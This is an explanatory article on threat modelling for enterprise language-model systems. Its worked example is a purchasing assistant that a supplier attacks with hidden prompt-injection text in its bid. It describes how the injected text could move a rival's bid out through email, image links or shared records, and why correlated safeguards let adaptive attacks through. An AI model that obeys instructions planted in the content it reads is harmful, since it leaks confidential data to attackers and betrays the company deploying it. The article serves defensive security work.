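# Threat Modelling for Company Systems Built on Language Models: Layered Defences and Attacker-Goal Models

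## Company systems built on language models, and how threats to them are modelled

A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Companies build these models into assistants that answer customers, search internal documents and handle correspondence. Many of these companies don't train a model themselves but rent one from a model provider, the firm that trained it and serves it over an API (an interface that other software calls over the network). They connect the model to their own data, often through software from other vendors. Threat modelling is the practice of working out in advance how a system could go wrong, by attack or by accident, and what to do about it. A security team can plan the defence by layering safeguards, so that one catches what another misses, or by starting from what an attacker wants and blocking every route to it.

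A company's threat analysis depends on how it runs its language model. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* lists three ways: train a model, operate one that somebody else trained, or call one through an API. A company that operates a model for its customers has to put the safety tools in place itself. A company that calls someone else's model has to ask what information each call gives away, and it inherits training decisions it had no part in.

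### How the parts fit together

A language model on its own only produces text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) therefore also counts prompts, retrieval components, memory stores, tool-call interfaces, plug-ins, monitoring and human operators as part of a deployed system. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, takes a similar view and adds that such a system inherits the threats of ordinary software as well as those specific to language models.

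When a user makes a request, the application first assembles the model's input. The input starts with the system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions about what the assistant is for and what it must not do. The application then adds the user's request, a description of the available tools, and anything the assistant stored in memory from earlier sessions. If the request concerns company documents, a retrieval step searches an index of them and adds the best-matching passages.

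The model then produces text, which may be an answer or a tool call. A tool call is a short structured passage that names a function and its arguments, such as an email address and a message to send there. Ordinary software, not the model, reads the tool call, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. An agent is a system that repeats this loop, choosing each step based on the last result. Its functions usually reach the mail server, document store or database through connectors, which are pieces of software that translate between the agent and those systems.

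The model proposes actions and other software carries them out, so a company can add its own check between the two steps. How much a bad output matters also depends on what that software can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database.

### A purchasing assistant

A manufacturer, for example, buys parts from several dozen suppliers. Its purchasing assistant reads the suppliers' emails and bids, summarises them for the buyers, updates the supplier records and sends emails, such as requests for missing delivery dates. The manufacturer is the enterprise, the organisation that deploys the system on its own data. It rents the model from a provider and buys the other components from two tooling vendors. One vendor supplies the connector, and the other supplies a guard classifier, a separate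 model that labels incoming text and proposed actions as acceptable or not.

| Part of the system | Who runs it |
|---|---|
| Language model and its safety training | Model provider |
| System prompt, memory, permissions, supplier records, stored bids | Manufacturer (the enterprise) |
| Connector to the mail server and the supplier database | First tooling vendor |
| Guard classifier | Second tooling vendor |
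| Content of incoming emails and bids | Suppliers, among them the attacker |

The attacker is one of the suppliers that wants to see its rivals' bids before submitting its own. It has no account on the manufacturer's systems and does not need one, because the assistant reads whatever the supplier sends. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call such an attacker an external-content adversary, meaning someone who controls emails, PDFs or web pages that the system will later retrieve or summarise.

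No company in the table controls the whole system. The manufacturer cannot retrain the model or retune the classifier. The provider receives the text of every call but cannot tell which suppliers are rivals.

### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The model receives the whole assembled input, including the system prompt and the supplier's bid, as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. Labels mark where each part begins. The model has learned to give those labels weight, but nothing forces it to do so.

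Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine never reads the input as a command. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no place to apply such a fix, because a model predicts the next token without distinguishing data from instructions. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. He doubts that anyone can fully fix this flaw in language models, although programmers can fix it in conventional software.

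A model can mistake data for instructions even when there is no attacker. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) set up a small model, Phi-3-medium, as a simulated email client. They told it never to act on requests inside emails, then asked it for a summary. One of the emails was a friendly note about a team event that included a request to reply with a confirmation, and the model issued the call to send one.

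They also proposed a way to measure the fault. Take a task *s* (judge the sentiment of a text), some data *d* (the text) and a probe *x*, a small unrelated request such as asking for the name of a group of crows. Run the model once with the probe in the data and once with the probe among the instructions. The separation score of a model *g* is the average difference between the two sets of outputs:

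sep(*g*) = E[ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

The first argument of *g* holds instructions and the second holds data. D is any measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and E averages over many triples of task, data and probe. A model that simply joined its two inputs together would score zero.

Outsiders often cannot see a commercial model's output probabilities, so Zverev and colleagues gave each probe a witness, a word that will hardly ever appear unless the model has answered the probe. For the probe asking what a group of crows is called, the witness is "murder". The practical score considers only cases where the witness appears when the probe is given as an instruction. It is the share of those cases where the witness is absent when the same probe is given as data. On a set of 9,160 cases, no model they tested separated instructions from data well, and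 rewording the prompt or fine-tuning the model either helped little or made it less useful. Those models are at least two years old and their scores are out of date, but the definition is still in use.

Developers have since trained models to rank instructions by source. In this instruction hierarchy, the system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks anything in a retrieved document or tool result. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with formalising it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the model's task into stages: identifying each instruction and its source, resolving any conflict in favour of the higher source, and applying that decision in the answer or tool call. In tests of three reasoning models, the stage that failed varied widely with the model, the task and the length of the input. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection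 as Role Confusion*, trace the weakness to how models identify the source of a text, which depends more on how the text sounds than on its label.

*ASIDE* (2025) instead builds the separation into the architecture, by rotating the internal vectors that represent data so that they differ from those that represent instructions. Models with this change scored better on separation even without dedicated safety training. But a manufacturer that rents its model cannot make this change. It gets whatever separation the provider has achieved, and it would be rash to assume that separation is complete.

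### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the system, and indirect when it arrives in content that the system reads for someone else. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect kind and demonstrated it on Bing's chat assistant, among other systems. An attacker could put the text on a web page where a search would find it, or email it. The likely targets they listed included personal assistants that can read and send mail and have access to private data, much like the purchasing assistant. They also warned that an injected instruction copied into memory can persist into later sessions.

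Jailbreaking means getting a model to violate its safety policies. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* treats it as a form of prompt injection, whereas Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish the two but acknowledge that they overlap. The distinction is useful for the manufacturer because its attacker does not need a jailbreak. The assistant is meant to email documents, and doing so causes harm only when a supplier receives a bid it should not see, so a model could still send that email even if it refused every dangerous request its provider had thought of.

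It is hard to say how common such attacks are. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes ranked lists of software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 list for language-model applications. OWASP (2026) says that hundreds of people contributed to that edition and that its research drew on thousands of real incidents. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be true, but no low count could contradict it, and the ranking is better read as practitioners' judgement than as a measurement. OWASP's advice is sound either way. It recommends that teams assume the model's instruction boundary will fail at some point, and that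 they limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach.

### Four questions

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) bases threat modelling on four questions. For the purchasing assistant, they might be as follows.

1. "What are we working on?" The team draws the system, usually as a data flow diagram: mail comes in through the connector, passes the guard classifier, enters the model's input, and leaves as summaries, record updates and outgoing mail.
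2. "What can go wrong?" A supplier's email could steer the assistant into sending out a rival's bid.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" The manufacturer can reduce the risk, remove the feature that creates it, accept it, or transfer it to somebody else.
4. "Did we do a good job?" The team checks whether it found real threats, whether anyone fixed them, and whether the exercise was worth the time.

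People often reword these questions. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* uses "a good enough job" in the last one, which suits beginners. Many teams also open with "What are we building?", but Shostack objects that this wording suggests the team must analyse the entire product, including finished parts that are expensive to change. In his view, each team is best placed to deal with threats to the part it is working on, and ideally the teams would then collaborate to find the threats to the whole. He acknowledges that some practitioners worry about "compositional threats", which appear only when someone looks at the parts together, but warns that as a team looks at more of the system, it is left with less that it can act on.

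That is sensible advice inside one company, but it leaves a gap when four companies are involved. The connector vendor can model its connector carefully, and the guard vendor its classifier, without anyone checking whether an email that the classifier passes can move a bid through the connector. The manufacturer has the best reason to check, but it did not create most of the system. Shostack, in a paper on power dynamics in threat modelling, observes that analysts in that position have different information, skills and choices from a system's creators.

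### Starting from assets, components or attackers

Methods differ most in where they start looking for what can go wrong. An asset-based model starts with what is worth protecting. For the manufacturer, that means the bids, the supplier records and the ability to send mail in its name. The team then asks how each could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability. *MATRA* (2026), a risk-modelling framework for agents, starts with this kind of harm. This approach also covers harm that involves no attacker, as when a model behaves unexpectedly and the software runs the resulting tool call anyway.

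A component-based model begins with the diagram and goes through it element by element. The best-known aid is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed at Microsoft in 1999. The name abbreviates six categories of threat:

- Spoofing is posing as someone else: a stranger writes to the assistant in a supplier's name.
- Tampering is changing data without authority: an email leads the assistant to alter a rival's delivery terms in the supplier records.
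- Repudiation is being able to deny an action: the logs do not show whether a buyer or the assistant sent a message.
- Information disclosure is data reaching someone who should not have it, such as a bid reaching a competitor.
- Denial of service is making the system unusable: a flood of huge attachments exhausts the month's model budget.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining rights one was never given: a supplier, who may only send mail, gets the assistant to do what only a buyer may do.

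Prompt injection has no category of its own in STRIDE because attackers can use it to carry out most of the six kinds of threat. STRIDE's great strength is that it requires a team to examine every element of the system, but the result depends on where the team draws its trust boundaries, the lines between zones with different privileges. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a study of a healthcare assistant, used eight trust boundaries. It treated each flow of data across a boundary as a possible attack path and assumed that flows within a boundary were secure. That assumption needs care with a language model, because once the supplier's email is in the model's input, it is in the same zone as the manufacturer's own instructions.

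An attacker-based model starts with a particular adversary and sets out who it is, what it wants and what it can reach. The model is precise about the adversaries it includes, such as a supplier who wants rivals' bids, but it omits any that its makers overlooked, such as a disgruntled buyer.

### Layered defence and attacker-goal models

Layered defence, or defence in depth, uses several safeguards, all of which an attack must get past. The provider trains the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. The guard classifier screens incoming mail, an action gate checks each proposed tool call before it runs, and a buyer approves unusual messages. Some of these are probabilistic controls, which depend on a learned model's output and therefore have an error rate. Others are deterministic controls, which are rules that ordinary software enforces, such as a list of allowed recipients. No single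 safeguard has to be perfect, and the team does not have to foresee the specific attack. How much another layer adds depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the existing layers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend defence in depth but observe that point defences, which each address a single threat, rarely combine well.

An attacker-goal model starts from an outcome that an attacker wants and works back through the steps that lead to it, usually in the form of an attack tree or kill chain. For the supplier to succeed, a rival's bid has to end up somewhere the supplier can read it. The assistant must therefore be able to open that bid while under the influence of the supplier's text, and have some channel to the outside. If either condition is missing, the supplier can't get the bid even if the injection works. David C passes on a rule of this sort from an exchange between Simon Willison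 and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This rule would block the access the assistant needs when a buyer wants all the bids compared in one table. Attacker-goal modelling also protects only against outcomes that somebody wrote down.

A company can use both, because layered defence is a way of arranging safeguards and an attacker-goal model is a way of finding threats. Working back from the stolen bid can show where layers belong, and several layers can guard one step. Published assessments already combine the methods. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* builds attack trees from threats identified with STRIDE. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) moves from STRIDE to attack–defence trees, which match countermeasures to the attacker's steps, and *MATRA* uses attack trees to link attackers' objectives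 and techniques with harm to assets. The two approaches can lead to different choices when money is short. If a manufacturer can afford only one more measure, layered defence might lead it to add a second classifier, while an attacker-goal model might lead it to rebuild the assistant so that it never has two suppliers' bids open at once.

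## Layered defence and the arithmetic behind it

Layered defence began as a military idea. A defender who expects to lose the front line prepares more lines behind it, so that an attacker who breaks through loses time and strength while the defender responds. The US National Security Agency later applied the idea to computer networks, covering staff and procedures as well as technology. Extra layers on a network also give defenders time to notice an intruder. An agent built on a language model can read an email and send a reply within seconds, which leaves defenders little time to notice an attack, so most of the benefit of layering has to come from blocking the attack outright.

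Layered defence is usually explained with the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial accidents. Each safeguard is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. In Reason's account, the holes open, close and move, and one bad management decision can open holes in several slices at once. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), which describes a seven-layer design for government chatbots, cites the model for the stronger claim that the chance of an attack getting through every layer is the product of the chances of it getting through each one. Reason's model includes no such calculation, and the claim holds only if the layers fail independently.

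Large suppliers of AI assistants now publish layered designs. Google's 2025 design for Gemini combines training against injected instructions, classifiers for incoming content, reminders in the prompt, removal of suspicious links and a confirmation step for risky actions. Microsoft's 2025 design groups its measures by whether they prevent injection, detect it or limit the damage. The last group includes deterministic blocks on known ways of leaking data.

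OWASP advises teams to plan for a model that gets fooled. In its 2026 list for language-model applications, it raised excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than it should have, to third place. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that both the expert vote and the incident data supported the rise. OWASP keeps a separate list for agents, which Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* dates to December 2025. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, that list's central principle is "least agency", meaning that an agent should have only the autonomy that a safe, bounded task requires. In September 2026 OWASP announced that it had taken in the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce such limits while an agent runs. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes the failures on the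 agent list as bad outcomes more often than bad output, which is a reason to place some layers of defence around the agent's actions as well as its text.

### The purchasing assistant's layers

Suppose the supplier emails its bid with a line of hidden text that tells the assistant to reply with a rival's bid. The manufacturer could set up seven safeguards against this attack.

| Layer | What it examines | What it can stop | Kind of control |
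|---|---|---|---|
| Document permissions | The account making the request and the document requested | The assistant opening bids that it has no right to open | Deterministic |
| Input filter (the guard classifier) | The text of incoming mail | Emails that resemble known injections | Probabilistic |
| The model's own training | The whole assembled input | The model acting on instructions in an email | Probabilistic |
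| Action gate | The proposed tool call and its arguments | A forbidden function, recipient or attachment | Deterministic if it applies rules, probabilistic if it uses a classifier |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | The destination of each connection | Data going to unknown servers | Deterministic |
| Human approval | Whatever the approval screen displays | A message that a buyer recognises as wrong | A person's judgement, with its own error rate |
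| Monitoring | Logs of emails, tool calls and blocked attempts | Further attempts after the first | Either |

Document permissions apply before the model reads anything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes three ways to enforce them in a retrieval system. The company can label each stored passage with access rights and filter by those labels during the search. It can keep a separate collection for each group of users, which gives the best isolation but prevents searches across groups. Or it can let the search return everything and then discard what the user may not see, which is the easiest method to build but the weakest, because only one filter then keeps restricted passages from the model. None of these stops the supplier if permissions depend only on the user, because the buyer is allowed to see every bid, and so is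 an assistant that works with the buyer's rights. Permissions help here only if they also depend on the task, so that the assistant can open only that supplier's file while it handles the supplier's mail.

The input filter judges a message only by its text, and an attacker can change the formatting, script, word boundaries or language while keeping the meaning. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that filters which look for particular wording are fragile. Patil's design therefore strips invisible characters and decodes disguised text before it classifies anything. The filter's position also matters. Darapaneni and colleagues model a classifier that checks the user's request but never receives the retrieved documents, and it lowers the success rate of indirect injection only from 80% to 76%. Those figures are illustrative, but they show why the manufacturer's guard classifier has to check emails,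 attachments and the bids already in the index.

The model's training is the only automatic layer that works on the company's instructions, the email and the bids together. The provider controls this layer, so its miss rate (the share of attacks it lets through) can change with a new version of the model even if the manufacturer changes nothing.

An action gate can enforce a rule such as "attach a file to a supplier's email only if it comes from that supplier's own folder". The rule holds however persuasive the email was, but it covers only attachments, so it doesn't stop the assistant from copying the rival's prices into the body of the message. A classifier that reads the body might detect this, with some error rate. A deterministic control like the gate, if the programmers built it correctly, catches every case its rule covers and no others, while a probabilistic control like the classifier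 misses some share of nearly everything.

Limits on outgoing traffic block a less obvious way to leak data. A link or remote image in a message can carry data in its web address, and a mail program that loads the image sends that data to the attacker's server. A list of permitted servers prevents this, but data can still leave in an ordinary reply to the supplier, because the manufacturer has to write to the supplier.

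A buyer who approves messages can stop such a reply if the screen shows the full text and the attachment, not just the recipient and subject line. TechRepublic describes a chain of failures, drawn from OWASP's agent guidance, that starts with a hijacked goal and ends with people trusting the agent too much. Human approval may therefore be weakest when the assistant has been reliable for months.

Monitoring can suspend a sender after several blocked attempts, though it cannot recall a sent email. The circuit breakers in Patil's design are similar, restricting or ending a session after a set number of violations. The manufacturer also needs a rule for when the guard vendor's service is down. Patil's design refuses the request if the safety classifier fails. A system that lets mail through instead has one fewer layer during the outage, perhaps without anybody noticing.

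### When miss rates multiply

Darapaneni and colleagues complain that people recommend layers without saying how much each one helps. They then set out the usual claim that if layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m*ᵢ, and the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability *m*₁ · *m*₂ · … · *m*ₙ. In their example, the model refuses 60% of direct injections, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. The miss rates are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, so the three layers together let through only 6% of injections. Patil multiplies estimated miss rates of 30%, 15%, 20% and 5% to get 0.045%.

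Nobody measured the inputs to either calculation on a working system. Patil's figure also covers only attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation. When Patil simulated four of the seven layers against many kinds of attack, they detected 72.9%. That simulation left out the human reviewers, and the two figures are not directly comparable, but a product calculated for one kind of attack is evidently a poor guide to the others.

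For two layers that examine the same input, an exact formula replaces the product. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, state it for attacks on language models. Let *b*₁ be 1 when the first layer misses an attack and 0 when it stops it, and define *b*₂ in the same way for the second. The miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between *b*₁ and *b*₂. Then:

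joint miss = *p*₁·*p*₂ + ρ·√( *p*₁(1−*p*₁) · *p*₂(1−*p*₂) )

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. The covariance of *b*₁ and *b*₂ is the joint miss rate minus *p*₁·*p*₂, and dividing it by the product of the standard deviations, √(*p*₁(1−*p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1−*p*₂)), gives ρ. When ρ is zero, the joint miss rate is *p*₁·*p*₂.

Suppose the guard classifier misses 10% of injected emails and the model's training misses 20%. The standard deviations of the two miss indicators (1 for a miss, 0 otherwise) are 0.3 and 0.4, so the second term is 0.12ρ.

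| Correlation ρ | Both layers miss | Second layer's miss rate on attacks that passed the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 0.02 + 0.036 = 0.056 | 56% |
| 0.67 | 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10 | 100% |

With these miss rates, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.67, because two layers can't jointly miss more than the 10% of attacks that the better one misses. At that maximum, the other layer adds nothing. Even at a correlation of 0.3, nearly three times as many attacks get through as would if the layers missed attacks independently.

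A company should ask about the figure in the last column before it pays for another safeguard. A vendor can truthfully report that its product misses 20% of a standard set of attacks. In the manufacturer's system, however, the product helps only by stopping attacks that the existing layer misses, and it may miss more than half of those.

Assuming independence also becomes more dangerous as the layers improve. Two layers that each miss 1% of attacks would jointly miss 0.01% if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, they jointly miss about 0.31%, or about 31 times as much.

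Alotaibi and Ahmed point out two limits of the formula. It assumes that both layers receive the same input, but in a running system an earlier layer may alter the text before the next one receives it. And because the largest possible correlation depends on the two miss rates, a value of 0.3 doesn't mean the same degree of overlap for every pair of layers. With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine the joint miss rate.

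### False alarms and repeated attempts

Each layer that can block an attack can also block legitimate work. If three layers each stop 2% of harmless emails, and their mistakes are independent, together they stop 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. For a manufacturer that receives a thousand supplier emails a day, that is about 59 wrongly stopped. If one email in the thousand is an attack, whoever reviews the blocked mail will find at most one attack among about sixty messages. The total would be lower if the layers' mistakes overlapped, and would stay at 2% if all three stopped the same harmless emails.

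A company can reduce the disruption by flagging doubtful messages and blocking only the clear cases. In Patil's simulation, this lowered the effective false-alarm rate from 13.8% to 2.9%. Reviewers must still check the flagged messages, so part of the burden moves to them from the suppliers. A reviewer who has dismissed fifty false alarms in a row is probably a less reliable safeguard than the team planned for.

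Attackers can try repeatedly. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in a hundred independent attempts. For the pair of independent layers above, which jointly miss 2%, the figure is 87%. Attempts that reuse the same email are not independent, since a filter will often treat identical text identically. But rewording an email takes almost no effort, and an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than these figures.

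Monitoring matters a lot in this calculation, even though it comes last in the list. If it cuts the sender off after ten attempts, the 63% falls to just under 10%, even if none of the layers that examine the emails improve. The benefit depends on the supplier having only one address to write from.

### Why separately built safeguards fail together

Engineers faced this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when some of them proposed making critical software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' answers by vote. The proposal relied on the teams making different mistakes.

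John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independent failures in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simulated missile-defence decision, and the researchers ran all of them on a million test cases. Most of the programs failed on fewer than one case in a thousand, but at least two failed together on 1,255 cases, far more often than expected if they failed independently.

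Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation the year before. Some cases are harder than others, and they are hard for everybody. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a program written to the specification fails on case *x*. Two programs by separate teams both fail on that case with probability θ(*x*)². The average over all cases is:

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two programs' individual failure rates. The second is the variance in difficulty across cases, which is zero only if every case is equally hard. So two programs whose makers had no contact can still fail together more often than the first term alone would suggest.

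The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose one injected email in ten is hard to recognise, and each of two classifiers misses 55% of the hard emails and 5% of the rest. Each classifier then misses 10% overall, and multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%. If the classifiers miss independently within each group of emails, the true joint rate is 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or 3.25%. Their misses have a correlation of 0.25, entirely because the same emails are hard for both.

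Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to teams that use different methods, so that each method has its own hard cases. The variance then becomes a covariance, which is small if the difficulty of a case for one method has little to do with its difficulty for the other, and negative if the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. The manufacturer can therefore judge a proposed layer by whether its hard cases are also hard for the existing layers. The guard classifier and the model's training both depend on the wording of the email, so an injection phrased as routine business is hard for both. A rule that compares an attachment's folder with the recipient's name does not depend on the wording.

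The cases so far have arrived by chance, but in security an attacker chooses them. Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied the argument to security in 2004, and Alotaibi and Ahmed's summary describes the adversary as the common cause of failure. In the example above, an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and adjusts to it, sends only hard emails. Each classifier misses 55% of those, so the pair misses 0.55², or about 30%, even though neither classifier has become worse. A miss rate therefore holds only for a particular mix of attacks, which the attacker can change.

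Safeguards for language models can also fail together for reasons specific to language models. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a judge model from the same provider as the model it checks, where an input that fools one fools the other. Their other example is Telugu written in Latin letters. If neither the input classifier nor the output classifier can parse it, miss rates measured in English do not apply to it. Alotaibi and Ahmed add that many safeguards operate on the same underlying model even when they share no training data, so text that makes the model behave unusually may disturb several of them. The manufacturer may not know whether its guard vendor built the classifier on the provider's model.

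Patil proposes combining layers from different fields, including network filtering, formal state tracking, anomaly detection modelled on immune systems, and review procedures from aviation. Patil argues that the correlation between two layers cannot be much greater than the overlap in the information they use, and that layers from different fields overlap little. The first claim is reasonable, but the second needs measurement, since a filter on meaning and a tracker of conversational drift may both depend on how a model represents the same sentences. Patil acknowledges that such layers can fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed object more generally that designers infer independence from how different the mechanisms look, and the seven safeguards they tested did not fail independently.

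### What a stack guarantees, and for which losses

Whether or not the layers fail independently, a stack of layers that can only block misses no more attacks than its best layer does, because no layer can let through what another stops. In the worst case, the manufacturer has paid for a second classifier that catches nothing the first one misses.

The guarantee holds only if the added layer does not rewrite the text in a way that helps an attack past the next layer, and the company keeps the other layers as strict as they were. A team that buys a second classifier and then loosens the first to reduce false alarms can end up with a higher joint miss rate than before.

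The best reply to the case against multiplying miss rates is that a second layer usually achieves more than the guaranteed minimum. Alotaibi and Ahmed stress that correlation shrinks the gain from a layer without removing it. The gain is *p*₁ times the share of the first layer's misses that the second layer stops, so it is above zero whenever the second layer stops any of them. With miss rates of 10% and 20% and a correlation of 0.3, the second layer reduces successful attacks from 10% to 5.6%. Multiplying the miss rates would give 2%, but a 44% cut may still justify the second layer, depending on its price, its false alarms and what else the money could buy.

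A deterministic control can eliminate misses in the cases it covers. If a rule blocks every attachment from outside the recipient's folder, the joint miss rate for that route is zero, however strongly the other layers' failures correlate. Some designs apply the same principle to the whole system by keeping untrusted text away from any model that can act.

Neither kind of control shows whether the manufacturer has protected the right things. Suppose the supplier's email contains an instruction to lengthen a rival's delivery time in the supplier records. No message leaves the company, so the limits on outgoing traffic and a buyer's approval of outgoing mail do not apply. Document permissions allow the change because updating records is part of the assistant's job. Monitoring may find it later, perhaps after the contract has gone to the wrong bidder. Only the input filter, the model's training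 and, if somebody has written a rule for record updates, the action gate could prevent the change. That is two or three of the manufacturer's seven layers, and the filter and the training are weak against the same emails.

Darapaneni and colleagues use their arithmetic to look for such gaps. In their model, a request that retrieves a document the user isn't allowed to see passes the model and both classifiers every time, and only document permissions stop it. They still think multiplication is the right starting point, because it shows which attacks have one control and which have none. Patil makes a similar check and finds at least three layers against each of eight attack families. But those families are techniques, such as gradual escalation or poisoned documents, and one technique can lead to a leaked bid, a corrupted record or a harmless wrong answer.

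OWASP's list can't settle the matter either, because its ten categories, which SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives in order, describe risks to language-model applications in general. Help Net Security reports that votes by practitioners made up 75% of the 2026 ranking and data from 6,639 incidents the other 25%. The incident data moved misinformation up two places, although the voters had put it near the bottom. Before this manufacturer can judge where an eighth layer should go, it has to work out whether a leaked bid would cost it more than a falsified delivery date, which depends on its contracts and its competitors.

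## Threat models built from the attacker's goals

Suppose the manufacturer decides that a leaked bid would cost it more than a falsified delivery date. It can then start from the leak and work out what a supplier would have to do to cause it. Security teams usually do this with an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top (the root) and the steps that lead to it branching below.

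### How an attack tree works

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) explained the method by asking how a thief might open a safe. The thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for the installers to fit it badly. Any one of these is enough, so they sit under an OR node. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, the thief must both listen to the owner and get the owner to say it aloud, so those two steps sit under an AND node.

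The analyst marks every step at the bottom of the tree as possible or impossible, then works upwards. An OR node is possible if at least one of the steps below it is, and an AND node only if all of them are. In Schneier's invented example, the only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner. Analysts can put costs or probabilities on the steps in much the same way. The method spread widely in industry, and according to *Semantics of Attack-Defense Trees for Dynamic Countermeasures* (2023), a 2008 NATO report advocated it for risk analysis.

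Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. Many ways of getting at someone's encrypted message don't require breaking the encryption, such as recording the passphrase as the user types it. A longer key doesn't prevent these attacks, though key length was what people generally worried about. Drawing a tree leads a team to check whether the attacker has to get past a safeguard at all before asking how strong it is, a step teams tend to miss when they start with the safeguard.

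A plain AND node does not specify the order of the steps. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formally defines an ordered AND, written SAND, which requires the attacker to complete the steps in sequence. Its example is a file server with two routes to full control. On one route, where each step depends on the one before, the attacker uploads a list of trusted machines, uses that trust to run commands remotely, and then exploits a memory error to take over the server. On the other, the attacker exploits flaws in two login components in either order, so a plain AND is enough.

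### A tree for the stolen bid

For the purchasing assistant, the root is "obtain a rival's bid". The supplier has to plant instructions in its own bid, then have the assistant load that bid together with a rival's, and then get the rival's data out. It has at least three exits:

- **Email:** the assistant sends the rival's prices to an address that the supplier reads.
- **Rendered link:** the assistant's comparison table includes an image hosted by the supplier, with the rival's prices in the image's web address, and opening the table leaks them.
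- **Shared record:** the assistant copies the prices into the notes on the supplier's own record, and the manufacturer sends each supplier an export of its record every week.

In the notation of Jhawar and colleagues, the tree is:

steal bid = SAND( plant, load together, OR( email, link, record ) )

*An Intuitionistic Linear Logical Semantics of SAND Attack Trees* (2018) lists rules for rewriting such a tree without changing its meaning. Under one of them, a sequence that ends in a choice is equivalent to a choice between sequences:

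SAND( A, OR( B, C ) ) ≈ OR( SAND( A, B ), SAND( A, C ) )

For the stolen bid, this gives three paths, one for each exit, and all three begin with "plant" and "load together". The manufacturer can now check each measure against each path.

| Measure | Email path | Link path | Shared-record path |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of allowed recipients | Closed | Open | Open |
| No outside links or images in the assistant's output | Open | Closed | Open |
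| No free text in fields that suppliers receive | Open | Open | Closed |
| Never two suppliers' bids in one session | Closed | Closed | Closed |

The list of allowed recipients closes only the email path, and only if it excludes suppliers while the assistant has bids open, since the attacker is a supplier. A manufacturer that adopted all three measures against single exits would close every path in the table, but giving the assistant another way to send data, such as calendar invitations, would open a new one. Keeping the bids apart blocks a step that every path shares, known as a choke point, so it also covers exits that nobody has listed.

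Planting is also a shared step, but it is a worse place to block an attack because the manufacturer has to read what suppliers write and its guard classifier misses some injections. Ordinary software can keep the bids apart if permissions depend on the session as well as the account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential does not by itself establish what an agent may do.

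Under this rule, the assistant can no longer compare bids by reading them side by side. The manufacturer could instead have it copy the price and delivery date from each bid into a form, one session per bid, and let ordinary software build the table. The tree also covers only the routes through the assistant. A complete tree for this goal would include a branch for a supplier bribing a buyer.

### Adding the defender's moves

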